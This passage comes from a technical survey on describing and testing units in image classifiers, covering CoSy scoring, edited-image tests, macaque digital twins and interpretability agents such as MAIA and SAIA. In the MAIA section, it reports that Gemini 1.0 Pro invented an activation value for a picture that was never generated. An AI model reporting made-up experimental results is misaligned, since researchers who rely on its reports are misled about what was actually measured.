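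Other researchers were less convinced. According to the English-language news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Hilton's objection does not directly apply to the last layer of an image classifier, where Cammarata's evidence is strongest. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on a language model, accepts that some neurons have unrelated roles.

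Colin and colleagues showed 481 participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that do not, then asked which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be correct half the time. They compared each of 80 neurons per network with the most common of the ten patterns found in the images that activate it most strongly.

On ResNet-50, people were right 78.8% of the time for neurons and 83.5% for patterns. Some trials were too easy because the two groups showed different kinds of objects, so people could answer without finding the unit's feature. When Colin and colleagues matched the kinds of objects, the gap widened, with people right 76.2% of the time for neurons and 85.1% for patterns. On VGG16, the figures were 77.1% for neurons and 81.5% for patterns.

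The results suggest that a neuron's top images often contain more than one pattern, and that separating them helps. Colin and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoder features, so the results do not show that those are easier to understand than neurons. They also extracted each pattern from a single neuron's top images, not from the whole layer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly finds that in AlexNet, principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, are easier to interpret than neurons.

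The figures in this dispute measure different things:

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kalibhat and colleagues (FALCON) | about 20% of units | whether a unit has more than ten strongly activating images |
| Mu and Andreas | 69% of 128 units | whether the concepts for the top 0.5% of activations are related |
| La Rosa and colleagues | about 15% of 128 units | whether the concepts in all five bands are related |
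| Cammarata | 99–100% of last-layer units | whether a neuron in an updated network is easily interpretable |
| Colin and colleagues | 76% of answers for ResNet-50 neurons | whether people can match a new image to a unit's strongest ones |

Unit 136, which responds to snow and dogs, could pass some of these tests and fail others. La Rosa and colleagues would probably count it as mixed. It might do well in the test by Colin and colleagues, because they drew the activating images from a neuron's top 150, and for this unit those could all show snow. Their participants also did not have to put the shared pattern into words, an ability that Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measure separately in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Cammarata might argue that the unit's role spread from snow to sled dogs and then to other dogs.

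Even if that history were correct, "snow" would be an inadequate description, because nobody could use it to predict that the unit responds to a dog on a lawn. A neuron can therefore be easy to understand in Cammarata's sense and still need more than one phrase to describe it.

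## Testing a description with generated and edited images

If "snow" is a good description of a unit, new pictures of snow should activate that unit. Photographs of snow are easy to find, but few datasets have a category for a free-text description such as "colorful festive settings". A text-to-image model can generate pictures from the description instead. The tester runs them through the network and checks whether they activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. Describe-and-Dissect and LINE use such pictures to choose a label, and agents such as MAIA generate them during experiments, but the same test can score a finished description from any method.

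### How CoSy scores a description

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues turned the idea into a benchmark, *CoSy* (short for Concept Synthesis), which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. It has three steps:

1. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) produces 50 pictures from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of real photographs, usually the validation images of its own training dataset. If the unit has an activation map, its mean becomes the activation.
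3. Two scores compare the activations on the generated pictures with those on the controls.

The first score is the AUC, which INVERT also uses. With n control activations a and m generated-picture activations b,

AUC = (number of pairs in which b > a) / (n × m).

The second score is the mean activation difference (MAD), which measures the gap in standard deviations:

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a).

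The AUC reaches its maximum when every generated image activates the neuron more than every control image, but the MAD can keep rising. A few very strong activations can inflate the MAD, though, while the AUC depends only on which image in each pair produces the higher activation.

In an invented example, a unit's exemplars all show spiders on webs, so its description could be "spider" or "spider web". Ten control images give activations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.05. The generator produces five images for each description.

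| Description | Activations on its pictures | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 6, 6, 5, 5, 1.5 | 0.94 | 3.5 |
| spider web | 7, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 1.00 | 4.7 |

Four of the five spider pictures activate the neuron more than all ten controls do, and the fifth activates it more than seven do, so the spider picture has the higher activation in 47 of 50 pairs. Both descriptions pass easily because the generator adds the usual surroundings. Four of its five spiders sit on a web, and most of its webs have a spider in the middle. The fifth spider sits on a bare wall, and its activation of 1.5 is the only sign that "spider" may be wrong.

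The meaning of the scores also depends on the control set. *VITAL* (2025), which synthesises images to show what a unit responds to, uses as controls the 50 real images that activate the unit most. An AUC of 0.5 against these controls means that the generated images activate the unit about as much as its best exemplars do, whereas the same score against ordinary photographs means that they activate it no more than random images would. For the spider unit, a useful control set would be photographs of spiders without webs.

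The test is slow. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on three V100 graphics cards to generate the images for three descriptions. At that rate, generating images for one description of each of the 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 would take nearly six days.

### Whether generated pictures can replace photographs

Kopf and colleagues first checked how closely generated images resemble real ones. For 50 ImageNet classes, they gave five prompts to two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade, and measured the CLIP similarity between the results and photographs of the same class. SDXL with the close-up prompt gave the highest similarity, 0.72, and "a painting of" gave the lowest, 0.64. The remaining prompts fell between 0.69 and 0.71. For the scenes in Places365, the simpler "photo of" worked best. The generator's random seed had little effect, with the average AUC across ten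 seeds above 0.99 for each of six output units.

The close-up prompt leaves less room for background, but it also makes the pictures more alike. With SDXL, the average similarity between two pictures of the same class was 0.89 for the close-up prompt and 0.84 for "photo of".

A network might still respond differently to a generated picture than to a photograph of the same thing. In four ImageNet classifiers, generated pictures of a class activated its output unit slightly more than photographs did, but the difference was small compared with how much it varied across classes. The correct class name scored an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on these units, and a random class name scored between 0.44 and 0.49. If the units responded to pictures simply because they were generated, random names would have scored well above 0.5. Hidden units could be more sensitive to whether a picture is generated, since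 training doesn't tie them to a single class. A tester can check this by scoring a few random descriptions on the same hidden unit.

A method can gain an unfair advantage if it uses the same image generator as the test that scores it. LINE normally uses SDXL to choose its labels, and CoSy uses SDXL to score them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to another generator, FLUX, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the older methods. On a test with real photographs, the two versions did about equally well. Some of LINE's lead on CoSy therefore comes from using the same generator as the test.

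The test also fails when the generator cannot produce images that match the description. Kopf and colleagues note that some concepts, such as "white objects", may be too abstract, and Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that medical and satellite imaging may lack good generators. Training a specialised generator takes time and may not help much, as Meissen and colleagues found when they generated non-activating tissue images. Held-out images from the field itself are safer.

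### The ranking in 2024

Kopf and colleagues scored three methods on 50 random units from a late layer of each of six networks. Each cell gives the AUC, then the MAD.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61, 0.69 | 0.93, 3.85 | 0.93, 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44, −0.08 | 0.95, 4.98 | 0.96, 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53, 0.12 | 0.78, 1.29 | 0.89, 1.67 |
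| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59, 0.37 | 0.95, 4.59 | 0.73, 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.82, 2.52 | 0.85, 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65, 1.11 | 0.92, 3.73 | 0.94, 3.54 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four of the six networks and ties for the highest on a fifth, but it also chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect has the highest MAD on five of the six. Neither method is clearly better on these results.

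MILAN scores close to chance throughout. Its descriptions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues argue that an explanation should be understandable in the first place. That is a fair objection to "nothing", but "white areas" could describe a unit accurately and still score badly.

FALCON also scored near chance in a layer-by-layer comparison of the methods in a ResNet-18. The filter that normally makes FALCON skip most units was switched off, which put it at a disadvantage. But even on the 27 units that pass the filter, FALCON scored below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. All four methods did worse in earlier layers, where they tended to name complex objects for units that seem to detect simple patterns.

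The ranking is sensitive to the vocabulary. Kopf and colleagues added the dataset's class names to CLIP-Dissect's usual 20,000 words and got an AUC of 0.95 on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Zaigrajew and colleagues left the class names out and got 0.87, though on a different sample of units.

Which method ranks higher also depends on the test. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared CLIP-Dissect with Describe-and-Dissect on four ResNets. On all four, CLIP-Dissect had the higher CoSy AUC, but Describe-and-Dissect had the higher simulation correlation, which uses real photographs. On the two networks trained on Places365, Describe-and-Dissect even beat LINE on simulation correlation. A high CoSy score is therefore good evidence that a description names something that activates the unit, but weaker evidence that it predicts the unit's activations in general.

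### Changing one thing in an image

Edited image pairs can settle whether the spider unit responds to spiders or webs. The tester changes one element of an image, keeps the rest, and compares the unit's activation before and after. A better generator would not settle this, because real spiders often sit on webs too.

Suppose an image editor makes three altered versions of a photograph of a spider on its web. The table shows how three units would respond.

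| Version | Unit for webs | Unit that needs both | Unit for either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider and web | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| spider removed | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| web removed | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| both removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three units would give high scores to generated pictures of a spider on a web, but the edits distinguish them. Removing one thing at a time is not enough, as the last column shows. Neither removal alone changes the activation, so a tester who stopped there might conclude that the unit ignores both spiders and webs.

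Newly generated images differ from the controls in many ways, and any of these differences could activate the unit. With an edited pair, the tester can attribute the change in activation to the edit. The pair can also start from a real photograph, so less of the image is synthetic. Edits can add features as well as remove them. For example, adding a web to a photograph of an empty window frame tests whether a web is enough to activate the unit.

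Zaigrajew and colleagues removed objects from images to test LINE's labels for units in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. Removing the labeled object, a volcano for one unit and a steam train for another, reduced each unit's activation to almost zero. Removing or altering a barometer lowered the activation of a third unit. These are selected examples, and in other cases the edit left the object in place or damaged the rest of the image, so the result could not show whether the label was wrong.

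Some precautions make such failures easier to spot. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits images to test the explanations that VLMs give for their answers, and uses a segmentation mask of the target object to check that the changes fall mostly inside that object. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) compares two damaged versions of an image, each with a square patch covering part of it. The patch is placed where it leaves the unit's activation lowest in one version and highest in the other, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference between them.

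*DiG-IN* (2023) reverses the procedure by altering a real photograph to raise or lower a unit's activation. The visible change suggests what the unit responds to. For a unit linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation brought out the sandy background, and lowering it removed the sand. The method needs no description in advance, so it can also correct a description that names the crab.

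### Activating and suppressing descriptions of monkey neurons

In May 2026, *Letting the neural code speak* applied the generated-image test to neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. Lad, Franke and colleagues studied 438 neurons in V1, an early area that responds to features such as edges, and 205 in V4, a later area that responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture. They tested the descriptions on "digital twins", network models that predict the recorded neurons' responses, rather than by showing the generated images to the animals. The V4 model computes each neuron's response as a weighted sum of features from an intermediate layer of a ResNet-50, so each modelled neuron is much like a direction in an image classifier.

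For each neuron, Gemini 3.0 Pro turned the description into 15 varied prompts, and Imagen 4.0 generated an image from each. The descriptions often didn't specify a feature's position, size or angle, so Lad and colleagues tried each image at many rotations and with small changes in scale and position, and kept the version that produced the neuron's most extreme response. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best image passed a threshold based on the neuron's responses to 1.2 million ImageNet images.

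| Area and description | Threshold | Pictures from descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, activating | above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppressing | below 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activating | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, activating | above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
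| V1, suppressing | below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppressing | below 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The comparison with random images probably overstates the gap. The random images went through the same search over rotations, but apparently the best of 15 was not selected in the same way. Since 5% of ImageNet images lie above the 95th percentile, the best of 15 random ones would do so for about 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotation. The result at the 99th percentile is more convincing, because the best of 15 random images would pass that threshold for about 14% of neurons, far below 84.4%, although rotating the images would raise the 14%.

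Passing a threshold is also easier than matching a neuron's exemplars. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million images lie above the 95th percentile, while the activating descriptions came from only the top 15 images. The results cover only neurons that the digital twins predict well, which are 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% of those recorded in V4. Lad and colleagues add that the captioner, the generator and the V4 model all learned from data that overlaps heavily with ImageNet, so the success rates may not hold for other kinds of images.

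CoSy tests only whether images generated from a description raise a unit's activation. Suppressing descriptions also predict what lowers it, and they can fail even when the activating descriptions succeed. In V1, the activating descriptions worked for nearly every neuron and the suppressing ones for little more than half. Loosening the threshold from the 1st to the 10th percentile raised the suppressing figure only from 47.8% to 59.5%, so for most neurons the description either worked very well or failed altogether. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different kinds of image may suppress a V1 neuron, too many for one description to cover. Language may also be too imprecise for properties such as the exact angle of an edge.

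They tested suppression only on neurons active enough at baseline for a drop to be visible. The same condition applies to artificial units. A sparse autoencoder feature is at zero for most images, so on those images it cannot fall further, whereas a direction in a layer can take large negative values. Low activations matter most for the units that *What is Missing?* (2026) examines, which activate when a concept is absent. Pictures of the concept should lower such a unit's activation, and removing the concept from a photograph should raise it.

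### Broader and narrower descriptions

Even if edits show that the spider unit responds to webs, the description "spider web" may be too narrow. The unit might respond to any thin lines that spread from a centre, including those in cracked glass and bicycle wheels. Pictures of webs would all activate it, so the description would still score 1.00. The description may also be too broad. If the unit responds only to webs covered in dew, and the generator tends to draw webs with dew, the score would again be 1.00.

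The AUC and the MAD can't detect these errors, because both compare pictures that fit the description with a general control set. Zaigrajew and colleagues also note that the two scores fail some of the sanity checks proposed by Oikarinen and colleagues.

Generating more pictures from the same prompt may not help test a description that is too broad. Kopf and colleagues generated 50 pictures each for "ladybug", "pug" and the increasingly general categories that contain them, up to "entity". They found no link between how general a word was and how much its pictures varied, so pictures generated from a broad description may show only a small part of what it covers.

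The tester has to vary the prompts. To test the description "spider web", they could use separate prompts to generate a dusty cobweb in a corner, a web in silhouette and a web without dew. A low activation on any of these images would suggest a narrower description. They could also generate images of cracked glass, lace and a bicycle wheel to test whether a broader description fits. If these activate the unit as strongly as webs do, "thin lines spreading from a centre" is the better description.

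## Agents that design and run their own image experiments

Choosing to test a spider-web unit on cracked glass or a bicycle wheel requires guessing what else might activate it, and the result of one test often suggests the next. Benchmarks such as CoSy follow the same steps for every unit and leave this guessing to a person. Agents use a VLM to do it. The VLM writes a small experiment as code, receives the unit's responses, and writes another. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, the first such agent for image models. An earlier agent from the same group could probe a system only with text.

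### MAIA's tools and instructions

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a VLM from OpenAI. The VLM receives the documentation of a small Python library and a task, such as describing one unit of ResNet-152. At each step it writes a single Python function, an interpreter runs the function, and the resulting images and numbers go back to the VLM. The library contains these tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
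| `neuron` | returns the unit's highest activation on each image, and a copy of the image with the less active regions darkened |
| `dataset_exemplars` | returns the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the unit most, darkened in the same way, with their activations |
| `text2image` | generates pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.5 from prompts that MAIA writes |
| `edit_images` | generates a picture, changes it with the editing model InstructPix2Pix, and returns both versions |
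| `describe_images`, `summarize_images` | ask a second copy of GPT-4V, which has no access to the hypotheses, what the images show or share |
| `log_experiment` | saves results, because later steps cannot use anything outside the log |

The task prompt also requires MAIA, after each experiment, to summarise what the activating images have in common and list several hypotheses, some general and some very specific. It should keep testing until it has confirmed or ruled out each one. The final output is a description and a short label. If the unit responds to several unrelated things, the description has to list them all, joined by OR.

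One questionable instruction has MAIA revise its hypotheses only when new images activate the unit more than earlier ones did. An image that fits a hypothesis but leaves the unit inactive is also evidence, and often more useful, because it can rule the hypothesis out.

### One run

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes MAIA's experiments on a single unit. MAIA first fetched the unit's exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It then hypothesized that the unit might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. The exemplars alone were not enough to tell which hypothesis was right, because a photograph of a man in a suit usually contains all three. MAIA therefore tested each hypothesis separately with generated and edited pictures. In one experiment, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face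 increased the unit's activation.

The code for such an experiment is short. This version uses invented prompts:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    start = ["portrait of a man with a bare neck"]
    change = ["replace the bare neck with a bow tie"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(start, change)
    values, masked = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, titles)
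    tools.log_experiment(values, masked, titles, notes)
```

The next table shows how a series of experiments could distinguish between the three hypotheses. The activations are invented, and the last three columns show whether each hypothesis predicts a strong response.

| Picture | Activation | Facial expression | Chin | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exemplar: man in a suit and tie | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
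| smiling man with a bare neck | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| the same man with a bow tie | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| cat with a bow tie | 7 | no | no | yes |

The second picture counts against the first two hypotheses, and the third shows that the response depends on the tie. The unit's response to the cat shows that it doesn't need a human face either. Rott Shaham and colleagues mention a similar comparison between a pet and a child, each wearing a bow tie. A careful experimenter would try a scarf next, because all four results would also fit a unit that responds to any cloth around the neck.

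### How well the descriptions predict activations

Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to describe 100 units in each of three networks: ResNet-152, the image encoder of a CLIP model (a ResNet-50), and the vision transformer DINO. The units came from early, middle and late layers. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of them, using the same library and instructions as MAIA. They interacted with the library a median of seven times per unit, and as many as 39 times for difficult units.

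To score the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the human expert, one copy of GPT-4 wrote 14 image prompts for each description, seven that fitted it and seven unrelated to it. For "intricate masks", the fitting prompts included a Venetian mask and the unrelated ones included a red bus. A second copy of GPT-4 then picked from all 42 prompts the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. An image generator turned the prompts into pictures, and the network processed them.

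Each cell in the table gives the average activation on the best-fitting pictures, then on the worst-fitting ones. DINO's units can have negative activations.

| Method | ResNet-152 | CLIP ResNet-50 | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99, 1.42 | 2.79, 1.74 | 1.03, −0.32 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37, 1.14 | 3.36, 1.55 | 0.46, −0.22 |
| MAIA | 3.50, 1.33 | 3.41, 1.75 | 1.93, −0.22 |
| Human experts | 4.15, 1.34 | 3.29, 1.89 | 2.77, −0.55 |

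The DINO column shows averages of the per-layer results, weighted by the number of units, because several of the published DINO averages do not match those results. The published averages that differ most are the score for MAIA's worst-fitting pictures (0.54) and both scores for the human experts (1.97 and −0.23).

On the best-fitting pictures, MAIA beats MILAN on all three networks, but the comparison with CLIP-Dissect is much closer. On the two convolutional networks, the gap in average activation between best- and worst-fitting pictures is slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect than for MAIA (2.23 against 2.17, and 1.81 against 1.66). Because a few units with very high activations can dominate these averages, Rott Shaham and colleagues also divided each unit's activations by their 95th percentile. On that measure, MAIA has the slightly larger gap (0.85 against 0.80, and 1.14 against 1.12). The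 two methods are practically tied on these networks, although CLIP-Dissect runs no experiments.

MAIA's clear lead is on DINO, and most of it comes from the 25 units in layer 9, where the best-fitting pictures averaged 6.31 for MAIA, 3.50 for MILAN and 0.81 for CLIP-Dissect. On ResNet-152, MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes entirely from the last stage (7.10 against 5.41). In the earlier layers, their scores on the best-fitting pictures differ by at most 0.05. Human experts did better than MAIA on ResNet-152 and DINO, but they described only 25 units per network, so their averages and MAIA's do not cover the same units.

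These scores rank the methods more than they measure accuracy. If every description of a unit is wrong, none of the 42 pictures may activate it, and the test then reveals little about any of the descriptions. The unrelated pictures are also easy to tell apart from the fitting ones, so the test, like CoSy, has difficulty with descriptions that are slightly too broad or too narrow.

In a second test, participants read a description of a unit and saw four sets of four real photographs from ImageNet. They had to pick the one set that strongly activated the unit, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test covered 25 units per network, with ten participants for each task.

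| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

Here all three columns cover the same units, and the human experts score highest on every network. The gap is largest on DINO, at about 14 points. MAIA's descriptions are therefore better than MILAN's but not yet as good as those of a researcher with the same tools.

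In the university class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) repeat the broader criticism that such evaluations do not show whether a description captures the unit's effect on the network. They still see an advantage in MAIA's approach, because repeated experiments can lead to explanations that a single pass would miss.

### Units with known rules

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic units with rules that they chose themselves, so the correct descriptions are known. Each combines Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text, with SAM, a model that outlines them. The unit's activation is Grounding DINO's confidence that the object is present, and the outline serves as its activation map. The concepts come from MILANNOTATIONS, the human descriptions behind MILAN, and the rules have three forms:

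- A single concept, such as "stripes".
- Either of two concepts, such as "trains OR instruments". If both are present, the unit returns the mean of the two confidence values.
- One concept on condition that another is present. The unit "dog, given a leash" responds to a dog only if the picture also contains a leash.

Experiments are useful for units that respond to one object only when another is present. For example, one unit responds to dogs only when they are on a leash. Its activation map marks only the dog, so a method that hides everything outside the map would probably describe the unit as "dogs". An agent can generate an image of a dog without a leash and find that the unit stays inactive.

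Judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk read the true rule and two descriptions, then chose the description that matched the rule better. For a unit with the rule "tail", the options included "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, the human experts' to MILAN's 83%, and MAIA's to the human experts' 53%. The human experts had again described only a quarter of the units. Because the judges had to choose one of the two descriptions, the 73% measures how often they thought MAIA's matched better than MILAN's, not how often MAIA's was correct.

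The synthetic units are also easier to describe than many real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues kept only concepts that Grounding DINO and SAM could find reliably. This excludes edge detectors and units that respond to a visual pattern shared by unrelated objects, such as the spoke-like pattern of flower petals and bicycle wheels. Most of the concepts are common nouns, which an image generator can draw and a VLM can name.

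### Removing and replacing tools

To find out which tools matter, Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA with only the exemplars and with only generated pictures. They report that both versions were somewhat less accurate than MAIA with its full set of tools. They also replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator. The table gives the scores by image source for the units that the human experts had described. Each cell again gives the score for the best-fitting pictures first.

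| Network | ImageNet exemplars | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53, 1.54 | 3.56, 1.33 | 4.64, 1.53 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2.34, 1.90 | 3.62, 1.75 | 4.34, 1.90 |
| DINO | 1.48, −0.37 | 1.98, −0.23 | 1.88, −0.27 |

With exemplars alone, MAIA works much like a VLM that captions a unit's top images, so the first column is a rough baseline for measuring what experiments add. Experiments help a lot on the CLIP network, raising the activation on images that fit the description from 2.34 to 3.62, but they add almost nothing on ResNet-152 until DALL-E 3 replaces Stable Diffusion. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. The results support this for the two convolutional networks but not for DINO, where the better generator made no clear difference. With about 25 units per network, the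 smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

### Where MAIA goes wrong

The most serious failure that Rott Shaham and colleagues describe is confirmation bias. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated the unit more than any exemplar had. It then stopped and gave a description specific to that picture, without testing other underwater scenes or anything else that might have the same effect. The picture may have activated the unit because of its colour, its lighting or an object in it. MIT CSAIL lists a closely related problem, in which MAIA draws a conclusion from too few results.

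The second copy of GPT-4V is meant to reduce this bias by describing the highlighted regions without access to the hypotheses. The log also contains an instruction to continue experimenting when activations fall below a threshold based on the exemplars. Neither safeguard would reliably have prevented the underwater mistake. The mistake could have occurred even if the second copy had described the picture correctly, and the activation was above the exemplars' level, so the instruction to continue would not have applied. A rule requiring several varied pictures before any conclusion would address the problem more directly.

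MAIA also draws wrong conclusions when its image tools fail. If it asks for a face without a bow tie and the tie stays, the neuron's activation doesn't change, which looks like evidence that the tie is irrelevant. InstructPix2Pix sometimes leaves an object in place, removes the wrong one, or changes far more of the picture than it should. It has particular trouble with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion tends to ignore negatives, so a prompt for a flagpole without a flag may produce a flag, and it also gives properties to the wrong object.

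Rott Shaham and colleagues dealt with this by telling MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, for example a plain shirt in place of the bow tie. This helped, but some edits still failed. They conclude that a person needs to supervise the agent to catch bad images and confirmation bias. They add that failing to find a behaviour does not show that it is absent.

Weaker VLMs had more basic problems. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with the open model LLaVA-Next and with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both understood the task, but they tended to describe the images instead of revising their hypotheses, and they often copied the sample code from the documentation. Gemini once requested a picture of a dog, then reported a made-up activation of 14.21 for a nonexistent picture of a cat lying on grass.

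### Later agents

The problem with open models persisted into the following year. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried MAIA with three open VLMs of 7 to 19 billion parameters. The models failed to write working code, accepted only one image at a time, and lost track of the images when the prompt was long. The researchers suspect this happened because such models were built mainly to answer questions about a picture. They used GPT-4o instead, which was cheaper and better than the original GPT-4V.

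By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) included a version of MAIA that labels sparse autoencoder features using open VLMs on local hardware. Several changes address difficulties that earlier open models had. The instructions are much shorter, to fit a context of 32,000 tokens. The exemplars come with the task, so the agent doesn't have to request them, and each piece of code should test only one to three prompts or edits. After 25 rounds, the system instructs the agent to conclude. This limits computation but forces an answer even for units the agent has not explained, so runs that reach the limit deserve a closer check.

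Zaigrajew and colleagues name OpenMAIA (2025) as another agent of this type. They contrast such agents, which can combine their tools in any order, with their own method, LINE, which repeats one fixed loop. LINE cannot edit a photograph or introduce a new kind of contrast to test, but it also cannot write faulty code, and it stores a score for every concept it has tried. If a unit responds to both snow and dogs, its scores could show both, whereas an agent that settles on "snow" early may never test a dog.

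The most substantial change to MAIA's design concerns when the agent may stop. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, introduced SAIA, which has to test its conclusion on new pictures before returning it. SAIA studies the score that a model gives to a class, such as "vase", and looks for other cues that affect the score. Its method needs only one number per image, so it should also work for a hidden unit. It has two stages:

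1. The agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, forms and tests hypotheses with much the same tools as MAIA until it reaches a conclusion.
2. A separate copy of Claude reads the conclusion and writes two sets of prompts, one for pictures that should score high and one for pictures that should score low. An image generator produces the pictures, and the model under study scores them.

If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA returns its conclusion. Otherwise the pictures and scores go back to the agent, which starts the first stage again. In one case, the agent had concluded that a model recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. Among the new pictures, those of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, and some classroom pictures scored low. The agent then narrowed its hypothesis to interaction with a child.

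This test is stricter than MAIA's own evaluation because both sets of pictures contain the object. Only the suspected cue differs consistently between the sets, while the rest of the scene varies. For the spider unit, the pictures predicted to score low would still show spiders, but without webs. If the unit detects webs, the description "spider" would fail this test, although it could easily pass a comparison with pictures of red buses.

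SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. If it reaches the limit of ten, it returns the conclusion that best separated the two sets. Li and colleagues report that the conclusions generally become more predictive with each round, and that SAIA clearly outperforms versions without this step. Like any description chosen for its score, the final one should be scored again on new pictures.

Li and colleagues extended the idea of synthetic units by testing SAIA on 130 models with built-in cues. One such model detects birds, giving a full score to a bird on a beach, a reduced score to a bird anywhere else, and a low random score to a picture without a bird. The cues fall into 18 types, including colour, background and the person shown. Some are deliberately unnatural, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. These cases matter because a language model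 could guess without any experiment that a suit detector responds more strongly in offices, but it would be unlikely to guess that one responds more strongly to women.

Guessing and recall are general problems in testing agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines tests in which an agent tries to reproduce an earlier human analysis. It finds that an agent can score well on such tests by remembering the published analysis or relying on superficial cues, and that the human analysis may itself be incomplete or subjective. An agent asked about a numbered unit in a well-known network could recall a published description. Withholding the network's name and the unit's number reduces this risk.

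Agents now also describe neurons in language models, as in the work of Tigges and colleagues, but their results concern text and provide little evidence about image units.

### What an agent costs

Oikarinen and colleagues timed several methods on all 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-50, using one RTX 6000 Ada graphics card. The times per unit are these totals divided by 2,048.

| Method | Time for the layer | Time per unit |
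|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | about 5 minutes | 0.15 seconds |
| MILAN | about 1 hour | 1.8 seconds |
| Describe-and-Dissect | about 55 hours | 97 seconds |
| MAIA with GPT-4o | about 255 hours | 7.5 minutes |

MAIA's calls to GPT-4o also cost money. Describing 100 units cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. Those totals include second attempts for about 10 ResNet-50 units and 20 transformer units whose first runs produced no description. At these rates, describing all 2,048 channels would cost about $1,300, and describing the 3,072 neurons in one layer of the transformer about $3,600. Prices for newer models will differ, but an agent will still need many more model calls than a method that sends a single prompt with exemplars.

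MAIA's extra cost is hard to justify for a whole layer. It performed about as well as CLIP-Dissect on the two convolutional networks in its own evaluation, and it did not beat simpler methods in a later crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues. They suggest that methods based on language models often produce descriptions that are too specific. MAIA's prompt may contribute, since it calls for descriptions like "dogs running on the grass" rather than just "dog".

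An agent makes more sense for a small number of units that a cheaper method has already selected. Good candidates are units whose exemplars always show two things together, units that different methods describe differently, and units that affect an important decision. For instance, when Rott Shaham and colleagues looked for unwanted cues in a dog classifier, they first narrowed 512 units to 50. An agent could examine those 50 for about $33, at $0.65 each.

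An agent is also of little use for images that its generator cannot draw convincingly, which may include tissue slides. The results for ResNet-152 suggest that agents add little in early layers. Where an agent is useful, its log is worth storing with the description because it lists the alternatives the agent tested. A reader could then check, for example, whether the agent tried a scarf when it tested the tie unit.

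## Comparing descriptions with human labels

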